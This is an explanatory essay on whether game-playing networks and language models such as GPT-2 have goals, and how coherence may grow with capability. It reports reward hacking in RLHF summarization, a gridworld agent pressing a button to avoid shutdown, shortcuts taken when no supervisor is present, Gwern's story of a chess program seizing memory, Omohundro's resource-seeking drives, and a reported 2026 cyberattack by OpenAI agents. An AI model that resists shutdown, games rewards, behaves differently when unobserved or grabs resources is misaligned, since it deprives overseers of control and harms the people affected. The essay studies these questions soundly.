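Her argument is a good reason not to infer a plan from fluent text, because people also produce fluent text without one. It is weaker evidence about goals, because people can pursue a goal without thinking about it, as when someone drives home while thinking about something else.

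Gary Marcus, a scientist and longstanding critic of deep learning, examined whether GPT-2's fluent text reflected a model of the world. In The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (2020), he described giving GPT-2 the start of a sentence to complete. In its completions, a person who grew up in Athens spoke fluent Greek, but one from Hamburg spoke fluent English. Two trophies on a table plus another made five, and four plates with one cookie each held 24 cookies. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, had said that a machine able to predict the next word perfectly would have the equivalent of understanding. Marcus replied that understanding a story means keeping track of objects and events, which GPT-2 did not do, and that people understand many sentences they would not have predicted. He also warned against judging GPT-2 by its published interviews. For every answer *The Economist*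 printed in one of them, it had left out four that were less coherent or less funny, so the coherence came partly from the journalist's selection.

Marcus's examples are directly relevant to planning, as is the complaint that AlphaStar could not reason about causes. A system that cannot work out how many trophies are on the table cannot plan around them. But this is a lack of ability, and counting the trophies correctly would not give a predictor a goal. Marcus also took the failures as a sign that researchers should invest in different approaches, but that did not follow, because GPT-2 might have been too small. A later comment in *Implications of GPT-2* pointed out that its successor, GPT-3, could do arithmetic without any special training.

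*Does GPT-2 Understand Anything?*, a defence of GPT-2, credited it with something like an intention. When the writer asked what "decapitated" means in a sentence about Indiana Jones ducking as he enters a cave, GPT-2's answers included "to chop off" and "to be cut down". The writer argued that if someone blocked the word GPT-2 was about to use, it would express the same thing another way, and that one could reasonably call this having an idea of what it wants to say.

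If one wording were unavailable, GPT-2 could still make the same point in another, because several wordings were likely continuations from the start. This would resemble the test in which a system keeps its goal after losing its usual means of reaching it, but the likelihood of the other wordings is a simpler explanation than a goal. Better evidence of an aim would be GPT-2 returning to its original point after somebody had pushed the text off course. The samples that drifted off topic without being pushed suggest that it was not good at this.

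### GPT-2 plays chess

Chess made it easier to compare GPT-2 with systems that play to win. In late 2019, Alexander asked Gwern whether GPT-2 could learn the game from written records. Gwern's collaborator Shawn Presser trained it on them and had a working player within a week. After an hour of training, GPT-2 played openings well but tended to make an illegal move around move 11.

In Slate Star Codex's *A Very Unlikely Chess Game* (2020), Alexander, a weak player by his own account, described playing chess against GPT-2. The game was fairly even until GPT-2, playing Black, moved its queen to a square where White's queen could take it for nothing. A reader who analysed the game explained that this move often gives check, because the white king is usually on the square at the other end of the diagonal. Alexander's king had moved away, and his queen was on that square instead. His opening had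 accidentally resembled a standard one, and GPT-2 played a move that would have been good in the standard position. Alexander checkmated GPT-2 on move 26.

The lost queen shows that GPT-2 was relying on familiar patterns, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 lacked the goal of winning. GPT-2 received only the list of moves and had to infer the position, whereas, as Gwern pointed out, even MuZero is given the board position at every turn. A person who badly wanted to win would also lose pieces if they had to play from a list of moves.

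One reader gave a better reason to deny that GPT-2 was trying to win. It was only predicting how the game would continue, so if its opponent blundered, it might predict weak moves for both sides, as in a game between poor players. Another reader asked how anyone could tell such prediction from trying to win, since the people in the game records had presumably been trying to win.

Suppose a chess program's opponent leaves a queen undefended, and in records of similar games, players notice and take it 80% of the time. A perfect predictor of those players' moves would give the capture a probability of 80%. A program that picks moves according to these probabilities would pass up the queen in one game out of five, while a program that plays to win would take it every time. Making the predictor more accurate would not remove this difference.

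Learning from text can also produce strong chess play. According to Nicholas Carlini, people discovered in 2023 that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a language model OpenAI had designed to write English, played at roughly the level of skilled humans. Assuming that a player this good will try to win helps predict its moves. But if the model is continuing the record of a game between strong players, the wish to win may belong to those players and not to the model.

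### The predictor and the characters it writes

The same distinction applies to ordinary text. OpenAI called GPT-2 "chameleon-like" because it adapted to its input. When the input began with "For today's homework assignment", GPT-2 produced a rambling essay on the American Civil War that reminded Alexander's readers of a student trying to reach a minimum word count. A contributor to *Two small experiments on GPT-2* suggested using this adaptability by writing a prompt in which the speaker claims to have won the top prizes in computing and mathematics, then announces an idea for making AI safe, so that a mediocre idea would be an unlikely continuation. Participants in *Implications of GPT-2* explained why this might work with a better model. A network that can tell how intelligent a speaker is will predict the speaker's next words more accurately, and a network that is good enough at predicting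 intelligent speech can also produce it.

The people whose words a network predicts often have goals. If the input contains the first few emails from a fraudster who is winning a pensioner's trust, an accurate predictor will continue as the fraudster would, with a persuasive request for money. If the pensioner replies that the bank has blocked the payment, the predictor will have the fraudster suggest another way to pay. The fraudster in the text is therefore goal-directed by the test of behaviour in new situations. Training never rewarded the network for obtaining money, and the same network will write a detective's emails just as readily if the input begins with those instead. The fraudster's emails could still cost a real pensioner money if somebody sent them.

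Acting on what the model writes can be unsafe even if the model wants nothing. The harm depends on which character the input leads the model to write, how well it can write that character, and whether people or machines act on the text.

The network's ability also need not stop at the level of the people who wrote its training text. For example, someone can make a web page that lists the product of two large primes, followed by the two primes. The page's author only had to multiply, but a network that predicts the page accurately has to factor the product, which is far harder.

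GPT-2 was far below this level, and its characters made poor agents. One dwarf both fought and did not fight in the same battle, and a character that inconsistent is unlikely to carry out a long plan. Each character also depended on the input text, so a few new sentences could replace it with one who wanted the opposite. Even when GPT-2 described coherent agents, it was not one itself, because no single set of aims fits what it wrote across different inputs.

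### Turning a predictor into an optimiser

Within months of announcing GPT-2, OpenAI trained a version with 774 million parameters to write what people preferred rather than what was most likely. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) described this work in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. In one set of tasks, the model had to continue a passage from a book in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style.

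1. GPT-2 wrote four continuations of the same passage, and a paid worker chose the best.
2. A second network, which started as a copy of GPT-2 with a new final layer, learned to give each continuation a score *r* that predicted these choices. If the four scores are 2, 1, 0 and 0, the predicted chance that the worker picks the first is e² / (e² + e + 1 + 1) ≈ 61%.
3. Another copy of GPT-2 became the policy. It wrote continuations, and training made the ones with higher reward more likely. The training method was PPO, which OpenAI had also used for OpenAI Five.

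The reward was not simply the score but

R = r − β × log(π / ρ)

Here π is the probability that the new policy gives the continuation, ρ is the probability that the original GPT-2 gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty for the difference. If the original gives a continuation a probability of one in a million and the new policy gives it one in a thousand, the logarithm of π/ρ is about 6.9, so with β at 0.1 the reward falls by 0.69. Without this penalty, the policy could drift into incoherent text that happened to score well.

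After training on only 5,000 human choices, the new policy beat the original GPT-2 in 88% of comparisons of cheerful continuations and 86% of comparisons of descriptive ones. Summarization took 60,000 choices and worked less well. The policy learned to copy whole sentences from the article. The paid workers preferred its summaries to human-written ones, but not to the article's first three sentences. OpenAI explained in *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) that it had asked the workers only to make sure that summaries were accurate. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some workers checked for it as a shortcut. The policy learned to satisfy the workers who judged it, which was not quite what OpenAI wanted.

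Unlike GPT-2's original training, this training also let the model's output affect its score. The policy wrote 24 tokens, and the reward depended on the whole continuation. If an early word made a cheerful ending more likely, training reinforced that word because of what followed, just as it reinforced OpenAI Five's attack on a tower. The network kept the same design and most of what it had learned about language.

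*The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd* describes a training run in which a coding mistake flipped a minus sign. GPT-2 then learned to produce only sexually explicit continuations, which the human ratings had marked as the worst text. The formula helps explain this result. If −r replaces r while the penalty still keeps the policy close to ordinary English, training favors the worst-rated text that still reads naturally. The scoring network had to learn what people dislike to reward what they like, so its scores could just as easily be used to train GPT-2 to produce what they dislike.

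The mistake resembles reversing the rule in tic-tac-toe, except that the searching player would recover as soon as someone corrected the rule. GPT-2 did not use the score when it wrote, so correcting the sign after training would not have changed its output until OpenAI retrained it. The incident is therefore clear evidence that training can optimise a language model for almost any reward, but not that the finished model pursues that reward when it writes. Its training episodes ended after 24 tokens, so this training did not reward it for affecting anything later.

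Developers then applied this kind of training to much larger models, rewarding them first for answers that people preferred and later for completing long tasks with software tools. Many of today's AI agents began as text predictors and became agents through this training, though it is still unclear how coherent their aims are.

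## Could these systems have revealed whether future AI would have lasting goals?

None of the systems from these years did anything that observers could trace to a goal outside its task. AlphaZero never deliberately lost a game to gain something in the next one, and OpenAI Five never interfered with the engineers who could shut it down. Sceptics could count this as evidence that deep learning does not produce lasting goals, but it is good evidence only if such goals would have been visible in a system that had them.

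### What a match or a page of text can show

A match gives a system many chances to look ahead, and a long match allows plans that take half an hour to produce results. A match also tests whether the system keeps pursuing the same goal under new conditions, but only when an opponent happens to block its usual methods, as the Zerg player with invisible Lurkers did to AlphaStar.

A match cannot show whether a system has aims about the outside world, because the system has no way to act on them. AlphaZero outputs legal moves and OpenAI Five outputs actions for its heroes, and neither kind of output can copy the program to another computer or affect the person running the experiment. The games also contained no overseer to deceive and no off switch to protect. Engineers could stop a training run at any time, but the network's input contained no information about the engineers.

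A match also cannot show whether a system has a goal that lasts from one match to the next. Everything reset after each match, and the finished networks did not learn from their public games, so losing one match could not help a system win a later one. A network whose goal was to win as many matches as possible over the next year would therefore have played exactly like one whose only goal was to win the current match.

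AlphaZero's designers also chose what counted as success, so its pursuit of a win is weak evidence about the goals a system might acquire without anyone choosing them.

GPT-2's text had a different weakness as evidence from game matches, which left no room for signs of outside goals. The text could be full of such signs even if the model had no such goals. People read it, so it could in principle have affected the outside world, but a page in which the narrator plots to escape from a laboratory may only be a good prediction of how such a story continues.

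| Property | Could a match show it? | Could a page of GPT-2's text show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Looks ahead | Sometimes, in situations that practised responses could hardly cover | Weakly, since stories usually lead up to their endings |
| Looks far ahead | Up to the end of the match | Within the 1,024 tokens the network can take in |
| Keeps its aim when conditions change | If something blocks the usual method | If someone pushes the text off course |
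| Has an aim about the outside world | No, because no available action serves one | No, because the aim may belong to a character |
| Keeps its aim between episodes | No, because everything resets | No, because nothing carries over to the next text |

### How far the evidence should move anyone

*Bayes' rule* gives the size of the change in belief that an observation justifies. Let L be the hypothesis that advanced AI built with similar methods will have lasting goals, N the hypothesis that it will not, and E the observation that a game-playing system shows no goals outside its game. Then

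P(L | E) = P(E | L) × P(L) / [P(E | L) × P(L) + P(E | N) × P(N)]

The numbers that follow are only illustrative. Suppose someone starts with even odds. If L is true, they expect a game-playing system to show no outside goals with probability 0.95, because the system is much simpler than the AI in question and has no way to act on such goals. If N is true, they put the probability at 0.99, leaving a little room for strange accidents. The result is

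P(L | E) = 0.95 × 0.5 / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.5) ≈ 0.49

The odds have moved from 50–50 to about 49–51. Seven independent pieces of evidence this strong would lower the probability of L to about 43%. But the evidence from these seven systems is far from independent, because most of them showed no outside goals for the same reasons, so the seventh adds almost no evidence beyond the first.

Rohin Shah's views illustrate how little this observation revealed about future AI. In *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, an AI Impacts interview from August 2019, he described networks trained by reinforcement learning as following heuristics that tend to go with high reward, without working out what would earn the most. Yet he guessed that if researchers reached human-level general AI within two decades using roughly the techniques of the time, it would have about a 70% chance of being a mesa-optimiser,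 a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve something.

Shah explained this with tic-tac-toe. An automatic search through possible programs for one that plays well would first find programs with rules such as "take the centre if it is free" and "block two in a row". If it continued long enough, it would come across minimax search, which never loses. Shah expected training on a wide variety of tasks to favour a similar shift from heuristics to search, because the usual training method is too slow and simple to supply a good response to everything. On this view, one would expect to find only heuristics in 2019 whether or not later systems become optimisers.

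But he expected the result to differ from Bostrom's AI. He thought its aims and abilities would be mixed together, as they are in people, and that it would be less likely to pursue power and resources in an obvious way. Everything the game-playing systems did is compatible with this uncertainty about future AI.

### Should a chess program have seized more computing power?

The absence of goals outside the game counts heavily against a theory only if the theory predicts that a game-playing system would show them. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro seemed to have made that prediction. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture, he warned that a chess robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources unless people designed it very carefully. A robot can't play chess once it is turned off, and more computing power helps with almost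 any goal. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) makes the same argument about money, which the robot could spend on chess books and tutors.

In the 2018 discussion under Shah's post on the coherence argument, one commenter compared this prediction with the behavior of chess and Go programs. These programs had become superhuman, found plans that people could not, and intuitively seemed fully goal-directed, but nobody had seen one shut down other programs on the same computer to free up computing power. The commenter thought a theory that could not explain this was not very useful. They added that a tree search would never find this strategy, though a chess program produced by simulated evolution might.

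Gwern called this unimaginative and described how a program like AlphaZero could learn to do it without knowing that other programs exist:

1. A tree search stores the positions it examines, so a bigger search needs more memory. Suppose the programmer forgets to limit this, or sets the limit wrongly.
2. When a computer runs out of memory, the operating system closes programs to free some. It may spare the chess program and close others, which Gwern had seen happen with runaway programs on Linux.
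3. The search can now use the freed memory to examine more positions, so it plays better for the rest of the game.
4. Training strengthens whatever led to better results, so the network learns to spread its search widely early in the game, until the memory runs out.

Gwern compared this with an evolved tic-tac-toe program that had learned to make the board so large that its rivals crashed. He conceded that AlphaZero's network might not be able to detect the benefit, but thought that a network with direct control over how the tree grows should be able to. AlphaGo Zero's training would not have rewarded the trick in any case, because each move got a fixed 1,600 simulations and spare memory would not have deepened the search.

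The first commenter replied that the story depended on details of the program and operating system, not on a general truth about agents with goals. A programmer who thought about memory could prevent the problem by capping the program's memory use, and a theorem about utility maximisers would not help anyone notice that a cap was needed.

Gwern's story shows that a program can affect the world in ways that a list of its legal moves leaves out, and that training can reinforce those effects. But the program in his story has a habit, not a wish for computing power. On a computer that responded to a memory shortage by closing the chess program itself, the network would keep spreading its search and crash. A system that wanted more computing power and understood what was happening would try something else. So even if someone had observed a chess program causing other software to close, this would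 not have been strong evidence for Omohundro's theory.

Others in the discussion answered that a chess program only looks for good moves within a universe of chess positions that its programmers defined. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from a university research project, made the strongest form of this argument. It held that an algorithm's goals have meaning only within the search space for which people defined them, so a chess program cannot, by definition, step outside chess to win. The post allowed that a wider set of actions would change this. It said that if someone taught chess to a military drone that can identify and kill people, nobody should be surprised when it kills its opponent.

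This explains AlphaZero's good behaviour well, since its search considers only legal moves, but it is less convincing as a general reassurance. Gwern's program leaves its search space by accident, and the drone leaves its own because its makers gave it more to do. An AI agent that types commands into a computer can close other programs as one of its ordinary actions, so the limits of its search space don't rule out that behaviour.

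The participants also disagreed about how easily developers could keep such a boundary. One found it intuitive that designers could make an agent care only about the world they had described, but was not satisfied with their own understanding of such agents. Another doubted that describing the right world is much easier than describing the right goal, and knew of no fundamental progress towards a system that maximises the number of diamonds in the physical universe. The first then agreed that the intuition was probably wrong. Another reply was that chess differs from the diamond problem because people can describe chess completely, which is true but also makes it a poor guide to tasks that nobody can describe completely.

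Another suggestion was that the behaviour might need more training than anyone had yet given a chess program. Without an estimate of how much more, no observation could count against it.

The first commenter was right that great skill and a consistent aim of winning are not enough to make a system seek resources, so Omohundro's chess robot example is wrong if taken literally. But his claim was about "sufficiently powerful" systems, and he defined an intelligent system as one that takes actions in the world to accomplish its goal. AlphaZero does not meet that description, so its behaviour is not evidence against his claim.

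### What the systems could reveal

The same systems were far more informative about abilities that the games required. Suppose someone in 2017 thought there was a 50% chance that model-free training could teach a network to pursue rewards several minutes away. They gave such training a 40% chance of beating the Dota 2 champions within a few years if it could do this, and a 5% chance if it could not. OpenAI Five's victory should then have raised their confidence to about 89%. These numbers are also made up, but many researchers expected long games to need new methods, so OpenAI Five could easily have failed.

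Researchers had to experiment on a trained network's internal activity to establish that planning itself can be learned. The Sokoban network learned to plan without a search program to run or imitate. The decoder study of OpenAI Five left open whether that system had also learned to plan.

Long games could also show how far ahead training can reach. OpenAI Five benefited from training with horizons of up to 6 to 12 minutes. But Berner and colleagues noticed that it used up resources and slow-recharging abilities more readily than people, who tend to save them for a better opportunity. This could mean that the network gave too little weight to the future, or that people save too much. The measured horizon lies within a single match, and extending it to an hour would not make the system care about the next match.

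The clearest lesson from these systems was that superhuman skill at a game does not require a general understanding of even that game. Before them, it was reasonable to think that a machine could not beat the best people at a long strategy game without understanding the game broadly. Berner and colleagues, who built OpenAI Five, wrote that beating the world champions once "does not prove a broad understanding" of the challenges that human players can present. OpenAI Five later lost repeatedly to one team's scattered attacks, and KataGo, though stronger than any person, lost to a trick that does not fool amateurs.

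This makes the absence of goals outside the game less reassuring, because a system with only a narrow understanding of its own game is unlikely to know that it runs on a computer someone might turn off.

### Experiments that would have separated the hypotheses

An experiment is informative only if one of its possible results is much more likely under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose researchers give an agent a chance to serve a lasting goal, and expect it to take the chance with probability 0.5 if it has such a goal and 0.05 if it does not. If they start at even odds, seeing the agent take the chance would raise their probability that it has a lasting goal to 91%, and seeing it pass up the chance would lower that probability to 34%.

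Hubinger (2019) proposed several such tests in *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*. In one, an agent sees its reward from the previous step as part of its input throughout training, and researchers then change the reward it sees. For example, a Dota 2 network that had always been shown points for destroying towers might now be shown points for losing its own. If it keeps skilfully destroying towers, training has built that aim into the network. If it starts giving towers away, its aim depends on a signal that somebody else controls. If it does neither well, it may have had only habits that suited the old signal. The test resembles the one in which experimenters make a rat dislike its food, and researchers can run it without looking inside the network.

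Hubinger also suggested giving an agent a way to raise its reward in the next episode, then checking whether it used this. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, ran a very simple version, with single rounds in place of episodes. In each round, an agent either cooperates or defects, and its reward also depends on what it did in the round before:

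| Choice in the previous round | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0, while one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the discount factor to 0, so that training counted only the current reward. As intended, agents trained in the ordinary way almost always learned to defect.

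The result often changed when the team added *population-based training*, which trains many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. An agent that tends to cooperate has usually cooperated in the previous round, so it scores well when the method compares agents, and its copies spread. With large populations, many agents learned to give up reward now for the sake of later rounds. A different method, which estimates the value of each action, produced mostly cooperative agents in three of five runs without selecting among agents.

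Developers therefore cannot rule out behaviour that serves the future just by making the reward short-sighted, because the way they choose which agents to keep can also favour it. But the agents that Krueger and colleagues used had a policy consisting of a single adjustable number, the probability of defecting. Such an agent cannot represent the next round or have a goal concerning it. Sacrificing reward now for reward later is a sign of a lasting goal only if no part of the training, including the selection between agents, favoured that sacrifice.

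The team could largely remove the effect by moving each agent to a different copy of the game after every round, so that another agent benefited from its cooperation. The same method did not work well in a simulated news service, where population-based training had led the recommender to change its users' interests faster.

A test that varies the length of episodes would avoid this problem. Imagine a farming game in which planting a seed uses up 5 points and yields 50 points after 200 steps. In training, every episode lasts 100 steps, so planting a seed always loses points. Some episodes start with a half-grown plant, which lets the agent learn what plants do. The researchers then run episodes of 400 steps and show the agent how much time is left. If it starts planting, it has combined what it knows to pursue an aim that extends further than any episode it has experienced. The researchers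 could also let plants survive the reset, to test whether the aim extends past the end of an episode. If the agent then planted in the last few steps, that would be much harder to explain by habit, because it would never have been rewarded for leaving a harvest to a later episode.

A further test could offer resources that are useful for many goals. Researchers could train agents on different tasks in a world where batteries power every tool, then introduce a new task and a new power source. An agent that seeks batteries because they are useful should learn to value the new source once it sees what that source does, and ignore batteries when no tool needs them. The network that kept collecting keys it had no use for would fail this test.

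By 2017, researchers had built small worlds with off switches and supervisors. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) describes one in which an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal worth 50 points and loses a point at every step. The agent has to cross a square that, half the time, stops it until the episode ends at step 100. A longer route passes a button that disables the stopping mechanism. If the direct route takes 7 steps and the detour 13, the direct route earns 0.5 × 43 + 0.5 × (−100) = −28.5 on average, and the detour earns 37. An agent trained on this reward should therefore learn to press the button.

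"AI Safety Gridworlds" (2017) includes an environment where an agent can press a button that prevents it from being shut down. Pressing the button would look like resistance to shutdown, but the agent may have learned to do it as it would learn to open a door, because it gains reward within the episode. In another environment, an agent loses points for taking a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, and it is trained both with and without the supervisor. Taking the shortcut when unsupervised would resemble a treacherous turn, but reward and punishment would have taught the agent to do exactly that. To find out whether an agent has a goal that shutdown would frustrate, researchers would have to disconnect the familiar button and offer a new way to avoid being stopped.

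They would also have to check that the agent understands its situation. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested four language models on text versions of these worlds without explaining the rules. One model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, seemed to accept being shut down and got close to the best possible safety score. Its record of play showed that it had mistaken the square that shuts it down for an object to collect. It walked straight into the square and, after being shut down, concluded that the object "must have been picked up".

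## Do more capable systems become more coherent?

The model walked into the shutdown square by mistake, and a more capable model would probably recognise the square. Its aims might or might not also be steadier. People who feared coherent agents expected unified goals to replace heuristics as systems improved, while sceptics expected more and better heuristics. For years, both sides relied mostly on argument. Since 2023, researchers have also tried to measure how coherence changes with capability.

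### A pressure towards coherence

Shah pointed out in 2018 that every policy maximises some utility function, so coherence by itself rules out no behaviour. In March 2021, Grace replied that coherence can still make some behaviour more likely. She also argued that a system's coherence depends on the preferences it really has, not on preferences an observer could invent to make its behaviour look coherent.

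One of her examples is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less access than the original $5 membership gave. An observer could interpret the assistant as wanting exactly this series of purchases. But if it really wants its user to have a membership, a better membership and money, and weighs these differently each time it compares two offers, then it is giving away money it would rather keep, so it has a reason to change.

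Grace described three ways in which waste caused by incoherence could lead to more coherent systems. A system may detect the waste and modify itself to reduce it, its makers or its training may favour versions that waste less, or more coherent competitors may beat it.

She expected a reformed system to resemble the original with fewer conflicts. If a system will trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to come to prefer one particular sequence of trades. The reformed system would also pursue its goals more forcefully. A company that alternates between two chief executives, one who expands into textiles and one who cuts everything outside the main business, gets less done than it would under either alone.

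Grace did not claim to know how strong this pressure is. Humans still have inconsistent preferences after hundreds of thousands of years, and the argument may not apply at all to a system without anything like preferences. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a summary published two weeks later, describes a "non-zero pressure" on systems that are already goal-directed to some minimal degree.

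In the discussion under Grace's essay, Richard Ngo objected that nobody could yet say what a system's internal preferences are. Grace had suggested identifying them by the outcomes that the system's actions tend to favour, but that test relies on behaviour, so Shah's objection applies again. Ngo compared utility to health points in a video game. A character dies when they reach zero, and real people also die after enough damage, but an engineer who tried to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would learn nothing about livers. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a theory of health points would be a great advance if it helped doctors decide whom to treat first. Ngo accepted that use, but he thought people who reasoned about the design of advanced AI in terms of utilities were making the liver engineer's mistake.

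Shah accepted the argument for systems that already care about something fairly simple. He objected only to the claim that a system's intelligence is enough to show that it cares about anything, and he questioned whether GPT-3 did. Grace then distinguished between having goals weakly and having them strongly. Shah agreed that her argument could explain how a system moves from having goals weakly to having them strongly, though neither knew how large the effect would be.

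The second of Grace's three routes matters most for the systems of the late 2010s. AlphaStar's parameters were fixed during a match, so it could not reform itself, and nothing in its play suggests that it noticed the conflict when it destroyed a factory and rebuilt it in the same place. Such a network could become more coherent only through training.

### Does training supply the missing goal?

Yudkowsky made this case under Shah's original post in the second half of 2026. He argued that almost any training that grades later outcomes penalizes strategies that run in circles. Evolution does the same to animals, which is why they mostly behave as if they rank the things they want. A system could in theory have an overriding preference for a history full of pointless trades, but training would remove it. As an example of trained systems pursuing results instead, he cited the cyberattack that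 OpenAI's agents carried out on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, which Kahn (2026) describes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*.

Suppose a warehouse robot earns 20 points for a delivery and loses one for every room it enters. The direct route passes through three rooms and earns 17 points. If the robot first walks around a loop of four rooms, it earns 13. Training makes the direct route more likely regardless of how the robot works internally, so training can remove the loop without anyone defining the robot's preferences.

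Another participant replied that the case for danger needs two premises. The first is that the system cares about outcomes. The second is that a very capable system that cares about outcomes will seek resources and resist interference. The coherence theorems can at most support the second. For example, a system that wants only to act at random satisfies its preferences perfectly by doing so. The participant accepted that training on tasks with checkable results is a good reason to believe the first premise, and strongly expected future AI to care about outcomes. But that expectation is a claim about what developers will do, so it needs its own evidence.

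The same participant imagined a school class playing on a pretend stock market. The pupils don't care about the money and only want prices to match their favourite funny numbers, so they pass up easy profits. Someone objected that these pupils would soon run out of money, leaving the market to players who traded consistently. This is Grace's third route, and it works even if nobody in the class values coherence. But it depends on the market taking influence away from anyone who trades badly. An AI system faces the same pressure only if its training or its competitors penalise the same kind of waste.

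The theorems therefore don't provide the missing goal, but training may. Yudkowsky's argument is a good reason to expect systems to be coherent about the results scored in training, but a weaker reason to expect coherence about anything else. For example, AlphaGo played carefully while the result was in doubt but gave up points once it was certain to win, because its training treated all wins the same, whatever the margin.

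In a later discussion of his post, Shah said he had written it believing that deep reinforcement learning alone would not produce human-level general AI. As the methods improved, he found the approach more promising, and therefore thought it more likely that powerful AI would be goal-directed. He added that it was still not clear that the approach would lead to such systems.

### Ranking ants, companies and AI models

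The machine learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed that more intelligent things tend to behave less coherently. People seem to be the cleverest animals, yet they sabotage their own plans and change their minds about what they want. When language models of the time behaved unexpectedly, they were doing something ill-conceived that a small change in the wording of the request might have prevented, and were almost never pursuing some other clear goal.

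Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea by surveying 14 scientists. Four listed a total of 60 AI models, living creatures, well-known people and human institutions. Five ranked the whole list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence, which he explained as how well a single fixed set of goals accounts for a thing's behaviour. He did not tell them his hypothesis. Within each category, the scientists judged the more intelligent things to be less coherent.

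The rankings are weak evidence about AI because they are based on the scientists' impressions. The scientists largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have understood "coherence" in different ways. Sohl-Dickstein also pointed out that clever behaviour can look incoherent to people who don't understand it. A crow may follow its aims as steadily as a sea anemone does, even though an observer can explain far fewer of its actions.

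A less coherent system is not necessarily less effective. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that effective ability is roughly total ability multiplied by the share of it that a system applies coherently. A system with an ability of 10 that applies 80% of it coherently has an effective ability of 8, while a system with an ability of 100 that applies only 30% coherently has an effective ability of 30. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the forum version of his post, mocked the inference from incoherence to safety, since it would imply that weaker creatures have nothing to fear from stronger ones. The scientists ranked people as less coherent than simpler animals, and people have driven many of those animals to extinction.

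Sohl-Dickstein's better argument for reassurance was that an incoherent AI's failures would not come as a surprise, because its faults would be obvious at every stage of development. A coherent AI with the wrong goal might instead cooperate until its goal conflicted with human interests, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. Sohl-Dickstein proposed watching for the point at which intelligence and coherence begin to rise together, as a warning that this more frightening kind of failure had become possible.

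### The same mistake or a different one each time

Three years later, Sohl-Dickstein and four colleagues replaced opinions with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran the same model on the same task many times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and *variance* is how much its answers differ from that average. Suppose a repair costs $100 and four AI systems each estimate the cost ten times.

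| Ten estimates | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Share due to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $130 every time | 900 | 0 | 900 | 0% |
| $70 five times, $130 five times | 0 | 900 | 900 | 100% |
| $120 five times, $140 five times | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| $99 five times, $101 five times | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Hägele and colleagues call the last column *error-incoherence*. An AI that competently pursues the wrong goal should make much the same mistake on every run, like the system whose answer is always $130, while an AI that loses track of what it is doing should make a different mistake each time.

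The experiments tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all available in the summer of 2025, usually with at least 30 runs per question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, questions about safety, and real software bugs to fix. Each bug fix was scored by which of the project's automated tests it passed. If a model's code fails the same one of four tests in every run, all its error is bias. If it fails each test in a quarter of the runs, the total error is the same, but 75% of it comes from variance.

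Across all the tasks and models examined, variance made up a larger share of a model's error the longer it reasoned or the more actions it took. Sonnet 4 gave a different answer almost every time it was asked about being disconnected, which makes it hard to say, at least in that test, that the model had a stable wish to keep running.

Hard questions tend to require more reasoning, so difficulty might explain the result. To check, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into the shorter and longer halves. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the longer attempts had more variance in their errors. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests an explanation based on the questions rather than the models. For many questions, a short argument may be able to make only one or two answers plausible, while a long argument can make almost any answer plausible.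 Comparing attempts at the same question does not rule this out.

Model size had no consistent effect on coherence. As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, they answered all groups of general-knowledge questions more accurately. Their errors became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones the share of error due to variance stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy. In Gemma 3 models, errors became more consistent with size in four of five groups of questions. The forum writer RobertM objected in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the "Hot Mess" paper's summary stressed the cases that fitted its theory.

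Sohl-Dickstein replied that two of the three kinds of evidence about size pointed clearly towards incoherence increasing with size. One was the 2023 survey, and the other was an experiment in which small transformers learned to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger networks soon came close to the right point on average, but their separate attempts remained scattered around it. This suggests that a network can learn where to go before it learns to get there reliably. The experiment provides little evidence about wrong goals because, as RobertM observed, the smaller networks missed the point through lack of skill. The evidence from actual language models is mixed.

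RobertM mainly objected to the word "incoherence". In the table, the system that outputs $99 or $101 scores 100% on incoherence although it is by far the most accurate, while a broken program that gives the same wrong answer to everything scores 0%. A powerful AI whose rare mistakes varied could score high and still carry out long plans. One of the paper's authors conceded that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency". In the revised summary, Hägele and colleagues refer to incoherence in errors and describe its relationship with intelligence as inconsistent.

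The author also distinguished consistency between runs from consistency within a single run. Suppose ten copies of an agent try to raise a shop's sales. One writes fake reviews for hours, another harasses former customers, and a third hides the delivery charges. The measure counts their differences as variance, yet each copy may pursue its bad plan very persistently. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* makes the related criticism that one measure of variance combines failures with different causes and remedies.

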